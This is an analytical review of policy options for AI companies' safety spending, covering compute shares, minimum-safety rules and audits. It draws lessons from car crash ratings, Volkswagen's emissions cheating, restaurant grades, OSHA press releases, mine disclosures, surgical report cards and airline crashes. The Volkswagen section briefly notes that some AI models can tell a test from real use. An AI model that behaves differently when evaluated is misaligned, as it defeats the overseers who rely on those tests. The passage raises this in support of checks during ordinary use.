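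These results depend heavily on the starting numbers. If a company already uses more than 64% of its compute for research, it is better in the model to take chips from research, no matter how many chips customers could use. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, and Gan concludes that Anthropic should take the compute from capability research. But that 73% includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so the research share could be below 64%. The results also depend on how much customers value extra compute. If the benefit falls off quickly as they get more, cutting a small allocation does them a lot of harm, and it is better in the model to take compute from research. If the benefit falls off slowly, taking compute from customers does less harm than taking it from research.

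The model helps show what the choice depends on, but a cautious economist might not base policy on its percentages, because it assumes the danger curve and has a regulator set everything. The company in the model has no goals of its own, and its rival appears only as a deadline. A real company in a race would see the choice differently. Gan infers from Anthropic's filing that the company values compute for research more than the revenue it could earn by selling it. If so, a company under public pressure would rather ration its customers' compute than slow its research. Those customers would then be giving up services for safety that mostly protects other people, which is the kind they have least reason to demand.

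### Minimum shares for safety

Requiring every company to devote at least a minimum share of its spending to safety directly addresses the race between them, because a careful company no longer has to fear that its rival will spend less. A company could sensibly support such a rule even if it would never adopt the same share alone.

Lifland and colleagues suggest that the US government could require leading companies to use, for example, at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. Companies would have to publish the code and results of the safety work, with limited exceptions, or donate the compute to outside safety nonprofits. Publication would spare auditors many of the difficult judgments about what counts as safety research, because a company that presented capability research as safety work would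 pay for all the chips but share the benefits with its competitors.

The drawback is that a company may keep its newest methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less relevant to its newest models. Lifland and colleagues would therefore start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies used all of it for capability, and raise it once the rules seemed to work. Anthropic's reported safety research uses roughly 4% of its total compute. A 5% minimum would require only slightly more, while a 25% minimum would require about six times as much.

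In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ptd (2026) proposes that AI companies devote 25% of their compute to safety once their models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. ptd derives the 25% from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20–30% of a plant's capital costs. The comparison is weak because engineers know fairly well what a backup cooling system does for a reactor, but nobody knows how much another 10% of compute would reduce the danger from an AI model. ptd admits that the number is a compromise that companies might accept.

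Dean and Larsen would limit capability research instead of setting a minimum for safety. In their made-up example, capability research falls from 64% of compute to 19%. Most of the freed compute goes to serving customers, which rises from 19% to 51%. Research with little effect on capability and programs that watch for misuse each rise from 4% to 11%. This limit would strain the company's finances less than a safety minimum, since the company can sell the compute it is no longer allowed to use for research. But most of the protection would come from slower progress, and less from the extra safety work.

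Either kind of rule needs someone to check how companies use their chips. Lifland argues that this is true of nearly every limit on AI research short of switching the chips off, because a company could always do the forbidden work on compute that nobody monitors. Dean and Larsen think determined cheaters could get past basic audits, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6% of a company's compute. That error would be tolerable if the required minimum were 25%, but if it were 5%, a company could evade the whole requirement undetected. In the main voluntary agreement of 2026, September's White House Accord on Super Intelligence, six AI and chip companies promised to monitor their models and accept independent audits, but Gan points out that the accord sets no minimum amount of compute for safety research.

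## Do buyers pay for safety once they can compare it?

There would be less need to force companies to spend on safety if buyers willingly paid for it. Cars offer evidence from both before and after buyers could compare models on safety. An American carmaker advertised safety two decades before anyone published scores that allowed this comparison, and the advertising had a modest effect at best. The scores changed what people bought and how companies built cars. However, the benefits went mostly to the people inside the cars, and for several years one of the tests improved protection for drivers much more than for front-seat passengers.

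### Ford's 1956 campaign

In September 1955 Ford began to advertise its 1956 models as safer in a crash. It raised its advertising budget by 30%, to about $21.8 million, and set aside a third of it to promote safety. Every car had stronger door latches, a steering wheel that absorbed some of the impact, and a mirror with a plastic backing to hold broken glass. Seat belts and crash padding cost extra. By March 1956 Ford was running new advertisements without the safety theme. Many people in the industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell," according to The Henry Ford's *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*.

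The sales record doesn't really support them. In *Seat Belts*, a history for the US Department of Transportation, Ronan (1979) reports that customers ordered 45% of 1956 Fords with the padding, which cost $16. Only 25% had ordered automatic transmission in its first year, and 4% had ordered power steering. Between 11% and 14% ordered seat belts, and more might have done so if Ford hadn't run short. Suppliers used to making about 50 buckles a month for aircraft had to make 1,000 a day.

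These figures come largely from Ford, but they are better evidence than a poll because they describe people who paid for safety. It is much less clear whether anyone chose a Ford over a Chevrolet because of safety. Ford's share of new-car registrations rose from 27.6% in 1955 to 28.4% in 1956, while General Motors (GM), which made Chevrolets, stayed at 50.8%. In 1957, after Ford had gone back to advertising style and performance, its share rose again, to 30.4%. GM had restyled its 1956 Chevrolets and Ford had hardly changed its own cars, so the safety campaign may have saved Ford from a worse year, as some of its executives believed. Ronan concludes that safety does sell. A more cautious conclusion is that the campaign did Ford no visible harm and may have helped it.

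GM seems to have worried that Ford's campaign would hurt the whole market. Ronan, drawing on the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, reports that GM executives pressed Ford to stop because talk of collisions would put people off driving. But the campaign also pushed GM to offer seat belts, which it had previously refused to do.

A buyer who wanted protection still couldn't tell whether a particular seat belt would provide it. Early in 1956 Consumers Union, a product-testing organization, bought and tested 39 brands. Two-thirds failed, including belts that Chevrolet and Pontiac offered as options.

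### Congress acted before buyers could

Doctors had for years been asking carmakers to do more. In 1954 the American Medical Association urged them to consider fitting seat belts in every car, and late the next year, Ronan reports, one of its delegates called for federal regulation. These appeals had little effect until November 1965, when Nader, then a young lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*. He accused the industry of leaving out features it knew would save lives, and in the first chapter he attacked the handling of GM's Chevrolet Corvair. GM hired private detectives to look for damaging information about Nader. After reporters exposed the investigation, GM's president, James Roche, apologized at a Senate hearing in March 1966. That September President Lyndon Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act.

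The law let the federal government set minimum standards for new cars, on everything from windshield wipers to crash protection, so public anger at GM ended up changing every company's cars. Purchases could hardly have done this, because someone who read Nader's book could refuse to buy a Corvair but had no good way to find out which other car would best protect a family in a crash. Ford soon returned to advertising safety. The Henry Ford's *We Can't be There to Fasten Johnny's Seatbelt before You Start* describes its 1967 advertisement for a light that reminded drivers to fasten their belts.

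### How crash-test scores work

A minimum standard doesn't help buyers choose between cars, since every car on sale has to meet it. In 1972 Congress called for a measure of how well different cars protect people in a crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ran the first tests in 1978, under its New Car Assessment Program.

GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2005), a review by Congress's auditors, describes how NHTSA crash-tested cars. NHTSA bought ordinary cars from dealers, and contractors towed each one into a rigid wall at 35 miles per hour, 5 faster than the legal standard at the time. The extra speed raised the crash energy by 36% and made differences between cars easier to see. Instruments in the crash-test dummies measured the forces on the head and chest, and NHTSA converted these into a probability of serious injury.

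At first NHTSA published the injury numbers themselves. After Congress asked for something easier to understand, it switched to ratings of one to five stars, starting with 1994 models. It later added ratings for side impacts and rollover risk. Since 2006, according to AAA's *Safety Ratings*, carmakers have had to print the stars on the window sticker of every new car.

The star ratings have limits that a buyer could easily miss. The frontal test crashes a vehicle into a wall, which is like hitting an identical vehicle head-on, so its ratings are comparable only between vehicles within about 250 pounds of each other. The test is also run at a higher speed than about 98% of frontal crashes in the United States, according to *A market systems analysis of the U.S. sport utility vehicle market*, so the best design for the test may not be the best for most crashes.

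Other organizations run their own tests. Euro NCAP, which began in 1997 with backing from European governments, motor clubs and consumer groups, also measures how badly a car would injure a pedestrian. It has displayed wrecked cars in public places to attract reporters. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is an American nonprofit funded by insurers, who save money when fewer people get hurt. It rates vehicles good, acceptable, marginal or poor on each test and gives the best performers a Top Safety Pick award. It can change its tests whenever it likes, whereas NHTSA generally asks for public comments first.

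That freedom is valuable because carmakers learn to do well on any fixed test. By 2004 the average rating for driver protection in NHTSA's frontal test was 4.6 stars, and more than 95% of that year's crash tests earned four or five. GAO pointed out that this left buyers little to compare and gave carmakers little reason to improve. Meanwhile, IIHS had designed a side test with a higher barrier, to imitate the front of an SUV, and rated 27 vehicles poor. NHTSA, which used a lower barrier and left head injuries out of the score, gave 21 of those 27 four or five stars for side impacts.

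### What the scores changed

Car dealers think good safety ratings help sell cars. IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings* (2013) describes surveys of dealers after IIHS released the results of a new crash test. Volvo dealers said they sold 41% more S60s in the week after that model earned a good rating than in the week before. Subaru dealers reported a 14% increase for the Forester, which also did well, and Jeep dealers reported a 2% decrease for the Patriot, which did badly. But a week is a short time, many other things could have affected sales, and IIHS was asking about the influence of its own work.

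Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, found a smaller effect with a much better method. A car that wins a safety award is probably better in other ways too, so comparing its sales with those of other cars would be misleading. But IIHS changes the criteria for its award most years, so the same test results may win one year and not the next. Duong and Scott used these changes to separate the effect of the award from the quality of the car, with data on new vehicles registered in Texas from 2014 to 2019. An award raised demand for a model by about 11%, which would take a typical model from 0.6% of the market to about 0.66%. Some of the increase probably came from carmakers and dealers promoting the award, which they could do only because IIHS had given it.

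*Are Coarse Ratings Fine?* (Liu, Ranjan and Shiller, 2020) analyzed monthly US car sales from 2013 to 2017 and found that buyers responded to the Top Safety Pick badge but not to the more detailed ratings that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also publishes. In a simulated market where every car had a precise safety score instead of the badge, driver deaths fell by 7.4% as people switched to safer models. When the simulation also let prices adjust, cars that were much less safe than buyers had believed became about 10% cheaper, and the drop in deaths was 5.2%.

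These predictions come from a model, and there is little direct evidence here about how ratings affect prices. The simulation also assumes that carmakers don't change their designs. A badge can give a company that has just missed the cutoff a stronger reason to improve than a precise score would, though a company that has already passed gains nothing by doing better.

It is harder to show that highly rated cars save lives, because careful drivers tend to choose them. Liu and colleagues estimated that driving habits alone made drivers of cars with the badge about 22% less likely to die. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) compared drivers in frontal crashes from 2012 to 2020. Those in cars rated good on one frontal test were 12% less likely to die than those in cars rated poor, after adjusting for vehicle type, vehicle weight and driver demographics.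 IIHS counted deaths per crash, so the result doesn't depend on how often drivers crash. But careful drivers may also crash at lower speeds, which could still explain some of the 12%. On the other hand, the benefit is probably larger in the kind of crash the test imitates, which the records don't identify.

### The side that IIHS scored

The small-overlap test in that study clearly shows how carmakers respond to a score. In an older IIHS test, 40% of the car's front hits a barrier, and by 2012 nearly every model did well. IIHS then introduced a harder test, in which 25% of the front, on the driver's side, hits the barrier at 40 miles per hour. The crash resembles clipping a tree or the corner of another car, and much of the force misses the structure that would normally absorb it. At first only about 10% of vehicles earned a good rating, and 40% earned a poor one.

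Carmakers reacted quickly. By mid-2016, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating. IIHS also crashed seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings on the passenger's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating on that side. Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The RAV4's cabin caved in up to 13 inches further than it had on the driver's side, and a door opened.

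When engineers removed the bumper covers, the RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue looked different on the two sides. The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked the same on both sides but held up much worse in crashes on the passenger's side, so even an expert couldn't have found the weakness without crashing the car.

IIHS also ran the older 40% test on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the Honda CR-V, and both did about as well as on the driver's side. Many carmakers design models to sell worldwide, and in countries where the driver sits on the right, testers run the 40% test on that side. So carmakers had a reason to make both sides strong in that kind of crash. Only IIHS ran the small-overlap test, and it scored only the left side. The contrast between the two tests is strong evidence that carmakers put the extra protection on the side IIHS scored.

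Carmakers may have had legitimate reasons for improving the driver's side first. Toyota said it did so because that was faster than re-engineering both sides, according to the Cars.com article *IIHS finds front passenger gets less crash protection*. IIHS had encouraged this approach because every car has a driver and many have no front passenger. But more than 1,600 front passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014.

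In 2016 IIHS announced it might start to rate the passenger's side. It then tested 13 midsize cars from the 2017 and 2018 model years, and ten earned a good rating, according to The Day's *Passenger side protection added to IIHS safety qualifications*. These results aren't strictly comparable with those for the SUVs, which are a different kind of vehicle. By 2023, though, virtually every vehicle IIHS tested earned a good rating on both sides.

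### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognized an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

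Volkswagen owners had little reason to notice the emissions cheating, because the cars drove well and the fumes mostly harmed other people. A stronger driver's side protects the driver even if the carmaker built it only to raise its crash-test score, but Volkswagen's emissions test results did not protect anyone who breathed the exhaust.

Some AI models can also tell a test from real use, as Bengio and colleagues warn. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect tests, but a model might learn to do so without anyone at the company intending it. Checks during ordinary use, like the ones that caught Volkswagen, would therefore be useful even when a company is acting in good faith.

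### Why airlines avoid the subject

Airlines have mostly tried to keep passengers from thinking about danger. In *Commercial pacification*, the historian Richard Popp studied American airline advertising from the 1920s to the 1970s, when airlines constantly needed new passengers and many people were afraid to fly. Advertisers treated this fear as a marketing problem, and often as something feminine or immature. *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, a Fortune article (Gioino, 2026), summarizes some of the unwritten rules Popp found. By the 1930s, airlines avoided pictures of mountains, night flights, large bodies of water and maintenance work, because any of these might make people think of a crash.

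Airlines haven't always avoided advertising safety. They often mentioned it in their early advertisements, and some still did in the 1980s, according to *Why Airlines Don't Talk About Safety In Their Ads* (Linshi, 2015). Pan Am advertised itself as the safest and most secure airline amid terrorist threats to transatlantic flights. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. Glen Winn, an aviation security expert, told Linshi that airlines had been very careful about such claims ever since.

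Gioino thinks that when Anthropic's Dario Amodei presents his company as the safe one, he implies that AI in general is unsafe, a mistake that airlines learned to avoid. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The polls Gioino cites show that Americans distrust AI, but not that Amodei's warnings caused the distrust. Amodei blames it on the industry's failure to deliver enough of the benefits it promised. Gioino also notes that the emphasis on safety has reassured corporate customers, so the same message may attract businesses and frighten the public.

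Airlines could stay quiet about safety because governments inspected them and investigated crashes anyway. AI companies face much less outside checking, so if they stopped talking about danger, the public might know less about it.

### Why a score can do what a slogan can't

A safety slogan reminds customers that the product could hurt them. A nervous traveler who sees an airline boast about its safety may decide to take the train. A careless company can also use the same slogan as a careful one. A comparison lets customers switch to a safer company in the same industry, so that company gains sales and the others have a reason to catch up.

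The comparison also has to come from someone the customer can trust. In 1956 Ford sent its dealers pictures of crashed Fords and crashed Chevrolets, but a customer could reasonably suspect that Ford had picked crashes that made its cars look better. NHTSA and IIHS run different companies' cars through the same crash tests and publish both good and bad results.

Safety ratings can encourage carmakers to build safer cars even if their advertisements don't mention safety. *More car ads promote vehicle performance despite dangers of speed* (IIHS, 2026) examined more than 2,500 television and online advertisements from 2018, 2020 and 2022, weighted by how much companies had spent on them. Performance was a theme in 43% and safety in only 8%. The share that highlighted safety fell from 11% in 2018 to 3% in 2022, yet carmakers kept building cars that did well in crash tests. Nearly every car earned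 good ratings, so carmakers may have had little safety advantage to advertise.

However, most of these scores measure protection for the people inside the car, and that protection can put everyone else at greater risk. Some experts told GAO that carmakers had made large vehicles stiffer to do well in frontal tests, which makes them more dangerous to smaller cars. According to research that Duong and Scott cite, making a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier can also raise the risk of death in the other vehicle in a crash by up to 47%.

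Frontal crash ratings currently give a car no credit for being heavy, although heavier cars protect their own occupants better. Duong and Scott estimated what would happen if the ratings counted weight. Buyers would have more accurate information about their own safety, but they would choose heavier cars, which would make the roads more dangerous. For every 100 pounds that the average vehicle on the road gained, buyers would choose a car about 7 pounds heavier, and the immediate cost in traffic deaths could reach $215 million.

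An AI safety score could have the same flaw if it covered only what customers want for themselves. Raters can also score harm to other people, as Euro NCAP does for pedestrians, but selfish buyers may ignore that part of the score.

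## Does publishing safety records change what companies do?

*Disclosure* is the publication of a company's safety record or test results, by choice or by law. It can inform buyers about their own safety, as most crash-test scores do, but it can also inform people who never buy the product, such as the company's workers or the neighbors of a chemical plant. Governments like disclosure because it is cheap and they often already collect the records. Economists have found that companies usually responded after their records came out. It is less certain that people became safer, and the most famous evidence that they did is probably wrong.

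### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station aired hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens over three evenings. A month later the county's supervisors voted unanimously to make restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998. County inspectors had been scoring kitchens for years, but restaurants hadn't had to show customers the results.

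Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose by about 5% after restaurants' hygiene grades became public. Revenue hadn't varied with a restaurant's score before the grades, but afterwards restaurants with an A earned 5% more than those with a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%. That fall is the strongest evidence that kitchens became cleaner, because inspectors could have started marking more generously once a bad grade could ruin a business.

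Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York City to South Korea, have adopted restaurant grades since then. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) identified debates over whether to adopt grades and found that officials and commentators cited the Los Angeles study's illness finding in 61% of them. The three researchers had believed the finding themselves until they were designing a randomized trial of grading around Seattle. They noticed that hospital admissions fluctuated too much to reveal even a 20% effect reliably, so they went back to the Los Angeles study to find out how it had detected one.

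The disagreement is about what to compare Los Angeles with. Jin and Leslie used the rest of California, as well as hospital admissions for digestive disorders that don't come from food, such as ulcers. In 1998 foodborne admissions fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% in the rest of the state. But their data began in 1995, just after the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had peaked in the south. The main cause seems to have been contaminated eggs from one large ranch, and the outbreak largely missed northern California. As egg producers adopted stricter controls, infections fell across the south, whether or not counties had introduced restaurant grades. In Orange County, which didn't grade restaurants, the reported salmonella rate fell by 41% in 1998, twice the fall in Los Angeles. When Ho and colleagues ran the original model on the rest of Southern California,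 as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, they estimated about the same effect as in Los Angeles.

The model also mistakenly used a single trend for foodborne and other digestive admissions outside Los Angeles, while letting them follow separate trends within it. From 1998, foodborne admissions were about 17% lower than before in both Los Angeles and the rest of the south, and other digestive admissions were 8% or 9% higher in both, so a correct comparison of the two areas finds no effect. The model instead averaged the fall and the rise in the comparison counties into a single decline of about 5%. This made foodborne admissions in Los Angeles seem to have fallen unusually far and other digestive admissions seem to have risen unusually far. The difference between the two came out as a 24% reduction.

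In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) reported that the decline in Los Angeles was still pronounced compared with northern and central California, but not compared with the rest of the south. They suggested that the grades might have improved restaurants across the whole region. In *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) point out that Jin and Leslie now accept the correction to the model, and give good reasons to doubt the regional explanation. San Diego is 120 miles from Los Angeles, and inspectors needed months to grade more than 20,000 restaurants, yet the supposed effect appeared across the region within the first quarter of 1998. Two additional years of earlier data also show that the decline began in 1994.

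The salmonella explanation is much more convincing, but the grades could still have affected health. The corrected estimate is imprecise. Even with data from 1993 to 2009, its margin of error includes a reduction of about 14%.

Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the inspection scores or the revenue, so those findings stand. But without the hospital result, it is harder to tell whether scores rose because kitchens got cleaner or because inspectors became more lenient. This is a real concern because Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and concluded that inspectors in New York differed too much from one another for the grades to be reliable. The evidence that customers pay attention is stronger. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced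 customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants reduced those intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning became less likely to receive a second.

### Toxic releases

Congress created the US Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, after the chemical disaster in Bhopal, India. Factories report their own releases of listed chemicals, and many of the figures are estimates. The government first published them in June 1989. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher reported air emissions, and that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in share value on the day the figures came out. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies whose shares fell most that day later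 reduced their reported emissions by more than others in their industries.

Publicity appears to have influenced investors, and their reaction appears to have led to cleaner factories, but the evidence that factories became cleaner depends on the companies' own reports. A factory can lower its reported emissions by changing how it estimates them, without releasing any less. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports with government air monitors and found that the monitors didn't always show the large declines that companies had claimed. Some of the improvement was probably real, but nobody can tell how much from the inventory alone.

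### Naming employers who break safety rules

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces workplace safety rules in much of the United States but inspects only a tiny fraction of workplaces each year. In May 2009 it told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to fines of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. Its director called this "regulation by shaming". OSHA didn't announce the cutoff publicly, so employers had no reason to aim for a fine just below it. Where the cutoff was $40,000, a factory fined $39,000 was therefore much like one fined $41,000, except that the second was more likely to appear in the local newspaper.

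*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this accident of policy to study how press releases affected other employers nearby. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at workplaces in the same sector within five kilometers. For comparison, earlier research had found that an inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 28% to 48%. Serious accidents fell too. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. A 2017 draft of the paper put that number at 40 or more, so the exact figure is less reliable than the basic finding. A 2022 presentation by Johnson showed effects up to 50 kilometers away.

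The publicity seems to have been essential. *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections*, a study of ordinary OSHA inspections, found that an inspection reduced injuries at the same company's other sites in the region but detected no effect on other companies.

Shaming led to substantial improvements at workplaces in areas where unions were strong, including workplaces without a union, but to no improvement where unions were weak. The most likely explanation is that workers used the bad news to bargain, which they could do only if they had some power. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) also reports that local news coverage made the press releases more effective. Johnson suggested in an interview for that article that social media might have some of the same effect where local newspapers have declined.

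Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, studied whether workers also respond by reporting employers. Using more than a million tips sent to OSHA, they found that tips about employers in the same industry and county rose by about 15% after 554 press releases. The increase appeared only when news outlets covered the press release, and mainly in states with high union membership. It lasted about six months.

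The 554 press releases led to about 400 extra tips, 172 extra inspections and, in the longer run, 144 fewer injuries. That is less than one extra inspection for every three press releases, so tips can explain only a small part of the deterrence Johnson found. Most of it must have come from employers who acted before an inspector arrived.

The fading effect of publicity also matters for AI companies, because a single wave of bad press could change how employees behave for a few months, while a safety research program takes years.

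### Mine safety records that were already public

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by requiring mine owners that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their safety citations in their financial reports. The Mine Safety and Health Administration had been posting the same citations on its website since 2000, usually within a day of an inspection. So the requirement gave the public almost no new information, but it put each company's citation totals where investors would see them.

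Even so, *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, a working paper by Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), found that citations per inspection hour fell by about 11% and injuries by 13% at these companies' mines, compared with mines whose owners don't report to the SEC. The two groups of mines had followed similar trends for a decade, and they responded alike to a 2006 safety law that followed similar disasters and applied to every mine. This makes it less likely that the declines happened because public anger after the explosion fell harder on large, well-known companies. Inspectors also don't seem to have helped the companies by recording serious violations as minor ones, since minor citations didn't increase.

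As coal mines became safer, they produced less per hour of work, which raised labor costs by about 0.9% of revenue. A mine owner that cared only about profit would have accepted this cost if it expected to lose more money from unsafe mines. Share prices provide some evidence for this. When a company had to announce that inspectors had found an imminent danger at one of its mines, its shares fell by an average of 0.41%, or about $20 million for a company worth $5 billion. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings, especially funds that advertised socially responsible investment. Some investors were probably worried about fines and closures, while others may not have wanted to own a dangerous mine.

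This study is the best evidence here that attention itself matters, because the audience changed while the records stayed nearly the same. A company could publish a thorough safety report on its website for years with little effect if the people whose opinions it cares about didn't read it.

### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

The clearest warning about the effects of disclosure comes from heart surgery. In December 1990, New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added figures for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing its own report cards in November 1992. Both states adjusted the death rates for how ill the patients were. Early studies found large improvements in New York.

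Those studies counted only patients who had the operation, so they missed anyone a surgeon had turned away. Suppose 100 patients look equally ill in the state's records, but the surgeon can see that 20 of them are much frailer. If the surgeon operates on all of them, 2% of the stronger patients and 15% of the frail ones would die, an average of 4.6 deaths. If the surgeon refuses the frail patients, and 25% of them die without the operation, the average rises to 6.6 deaths, but the surgeon's published death rate falls from 4.6% to 2%.

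*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) avoided this problem by studying elderly Americans who went to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery, so surgeons' choices about whom to operate on did not affect who was studied. It compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in other states from 1987 to 1994. The report cards did some good, since more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for them, as NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients* explains. But bypass surgery shifted towards healthier patients, costs rose, and health outcomes got worse, especially for the very ill. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

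In one survey, 63% of surgeons said that because of the report cards they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery. But other surveys found that the report cards had little effect on doctors' decisions.

Defenders of report cards can fairly object that the data end in 1994, before hospitals had much time to improve, and Dranove and colleagues themselves mention anecdotes of later improvements in New York. The conclusion also assumes that heart care in the two states would have followed the national trend without report cards. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) describes a later study by Chen and Meinecke. Like Dranove and colleagues, they found that providers both selected patients and improved quality when the results were public, so the same pressure may lead hospitals to improve care and to avoid difficult patients.

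An AI company can choose which safety tests to publish, much as a hospital could improve its record by turning away frail patients. Leslie similarly suggested that health insurers might change their behavior to earn the best grade, even when the criteria didn't suit them (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005).

### Would it work for AI companies?

Disclosure worked better in some of these industries partly because they had a measurable outcome, an independent inspector, comparable units and an audience able to act.

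| Industry | What was published | Who measured it | Who could act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | Hygiene grades | County inspectors | Diners |
| Factories | Toxic releases | The companies | Investors and neighbors |
| Workplaces | Serious violations | OSHA inspectors | Workers, where unions were strong |
| Mines | Safety citations | Federal inspectors | Investors |
| Heart surgery | Deaths after operations | State agencies | Patients and their doctors |

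AI companies partly meet the first condition. Testers can count how often a model helps an attacker or breaks a rule it was given, and users can report harm. But the number of catastrophes so far is little help in estimating the chance of one next year. It is also unclear which small failures of an AI model predict a disaster, whereas a mine has many small accidents that signal larger ones.

The lack of an independent inspector is a bigger problem. The law requires federal inspectors to visit every underground mine at least four times a year, and mine owners can't edit what the inspectors publish. METR, by contrast, needed Anthropic's agreement to study its internal data and had to accept redactions. Much of what AI companies disclose is more like the toxics inventory, for which companies do their own measuring.

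AI companies' safety records are also hard to compare. Los Angeles inspectors could apply one scoring system to more than 20,000 restaurants, but the few leading AI companies replace their models often and rarely report results on the same safety tests. Nor can customers safely assume that a company that publishes nothing has something to hide. When Maricopa County, Arizona, let restaurants decide whether to show their grades, many of the very best chose not to, the American Economic Association reports. Researchers would also struggle to find out whether disclosure had worked, because there are so few similar companies to compare.

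The most promising thing about publishing AI companies' safety records is who would read them. Senior AI researchers are hard to replace, so they have some of the bargaining power that unions gave workers in Johnson's study, though they would often be using it to protect strangers rather than themselves. Investors could also respond if AI companies had to include independently checked safety records in their financial reports. Even investors who care only about profit have a reason to read mine safety citations, because inspectors can fine a company or close its mine. But they would worry much less about a bad safety report on an AI model if no regulator or court could penalize the company for it.

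## Who pays after an accident, one company or the whole industry?

The public learns something about a company's safety from an accident, even if the company publishes nothing. Customers may then turn against that company alone, or against every company that makes the same kind of product. Each company has its own reason to be careful if customers blame only the company at fault, but when they blame the whole industry, a careful company suffers for its rivals' mistakes and gains less from its own care.

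Suppose five companies of equal size sell similar products, and an accident at any of them causes $1 billion in lost sales. A safety measure costs a company $30 million a year and lowers its annual chance of an accident by five percentage points, which prevents $50 million of expected losses a year. A company buys the measure if it bears the whole loss from its own accidents, but not if all five share the loss equally, because the measure then saves it only $10 million a year.

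This is another collective action problem. Each company would come out $20 million ahead if all five bought the measure, but one that left it to the other four would pay nothing and come out $40 million ahead. The companies therefore have a reason to police one another, and a penalty of more than $20 million a year for skipping the measure would be enough to make buying it the better choice. They would have much less reason to police one another if customers moved to a competitor after an accident, because one company's accident would then benefit the others.

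### Airline crashes

Insurance covers most of an airline's direct costs after a crash, but an airline can't insure against losing passengers. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, estimated how far passenger numbers at US airlines fell below their expected level after crashes between 1960 and 1985. They found little or no effect before deregulation and only weak signs of one afterwards. According to Savage's research review in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, the loss was temporary and came to about 10–15% of one month's traffic, or roughly 1% of a year's. The airlines' share value fell by an average of $4.5 million, a statistically significant drop but very small compared with the full cost of a crash to society.

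Those averages include crashes that the airline could hardly have prevented. Mitchell and Maloney (1989) separated crashes by cause and found that an airline's share price fell after crashes that were its fault but not after others.

Passengers have a harder time than investors assigning blame. Savage points out that crashes are rare and often have bizarre causes, so a passenger may not know whether the airline, the weather or bad luck was responsible. An airline that cuts its safety spending may also go several years without a visibly worse record while it keeps the savings, which might appeal to an airline close to bankruptcy.

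An airline's crash sometimes costs its rivals business too. Savage describes a study of Taiwan from 1981 to 1999, in which an airline lost about 22% of its monthly traffic for two and a half months after a crash, while other airlines temporarily lost 5%. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, looked at the share prices of airlines that hadn't crashed. An airline that flies the same routes as the one that crashed can pick up its passengers, but an airline that flies elsewhere can only lose from a general fear of flying. They measured how much the routes overlapped to separate these two effects, and found both.

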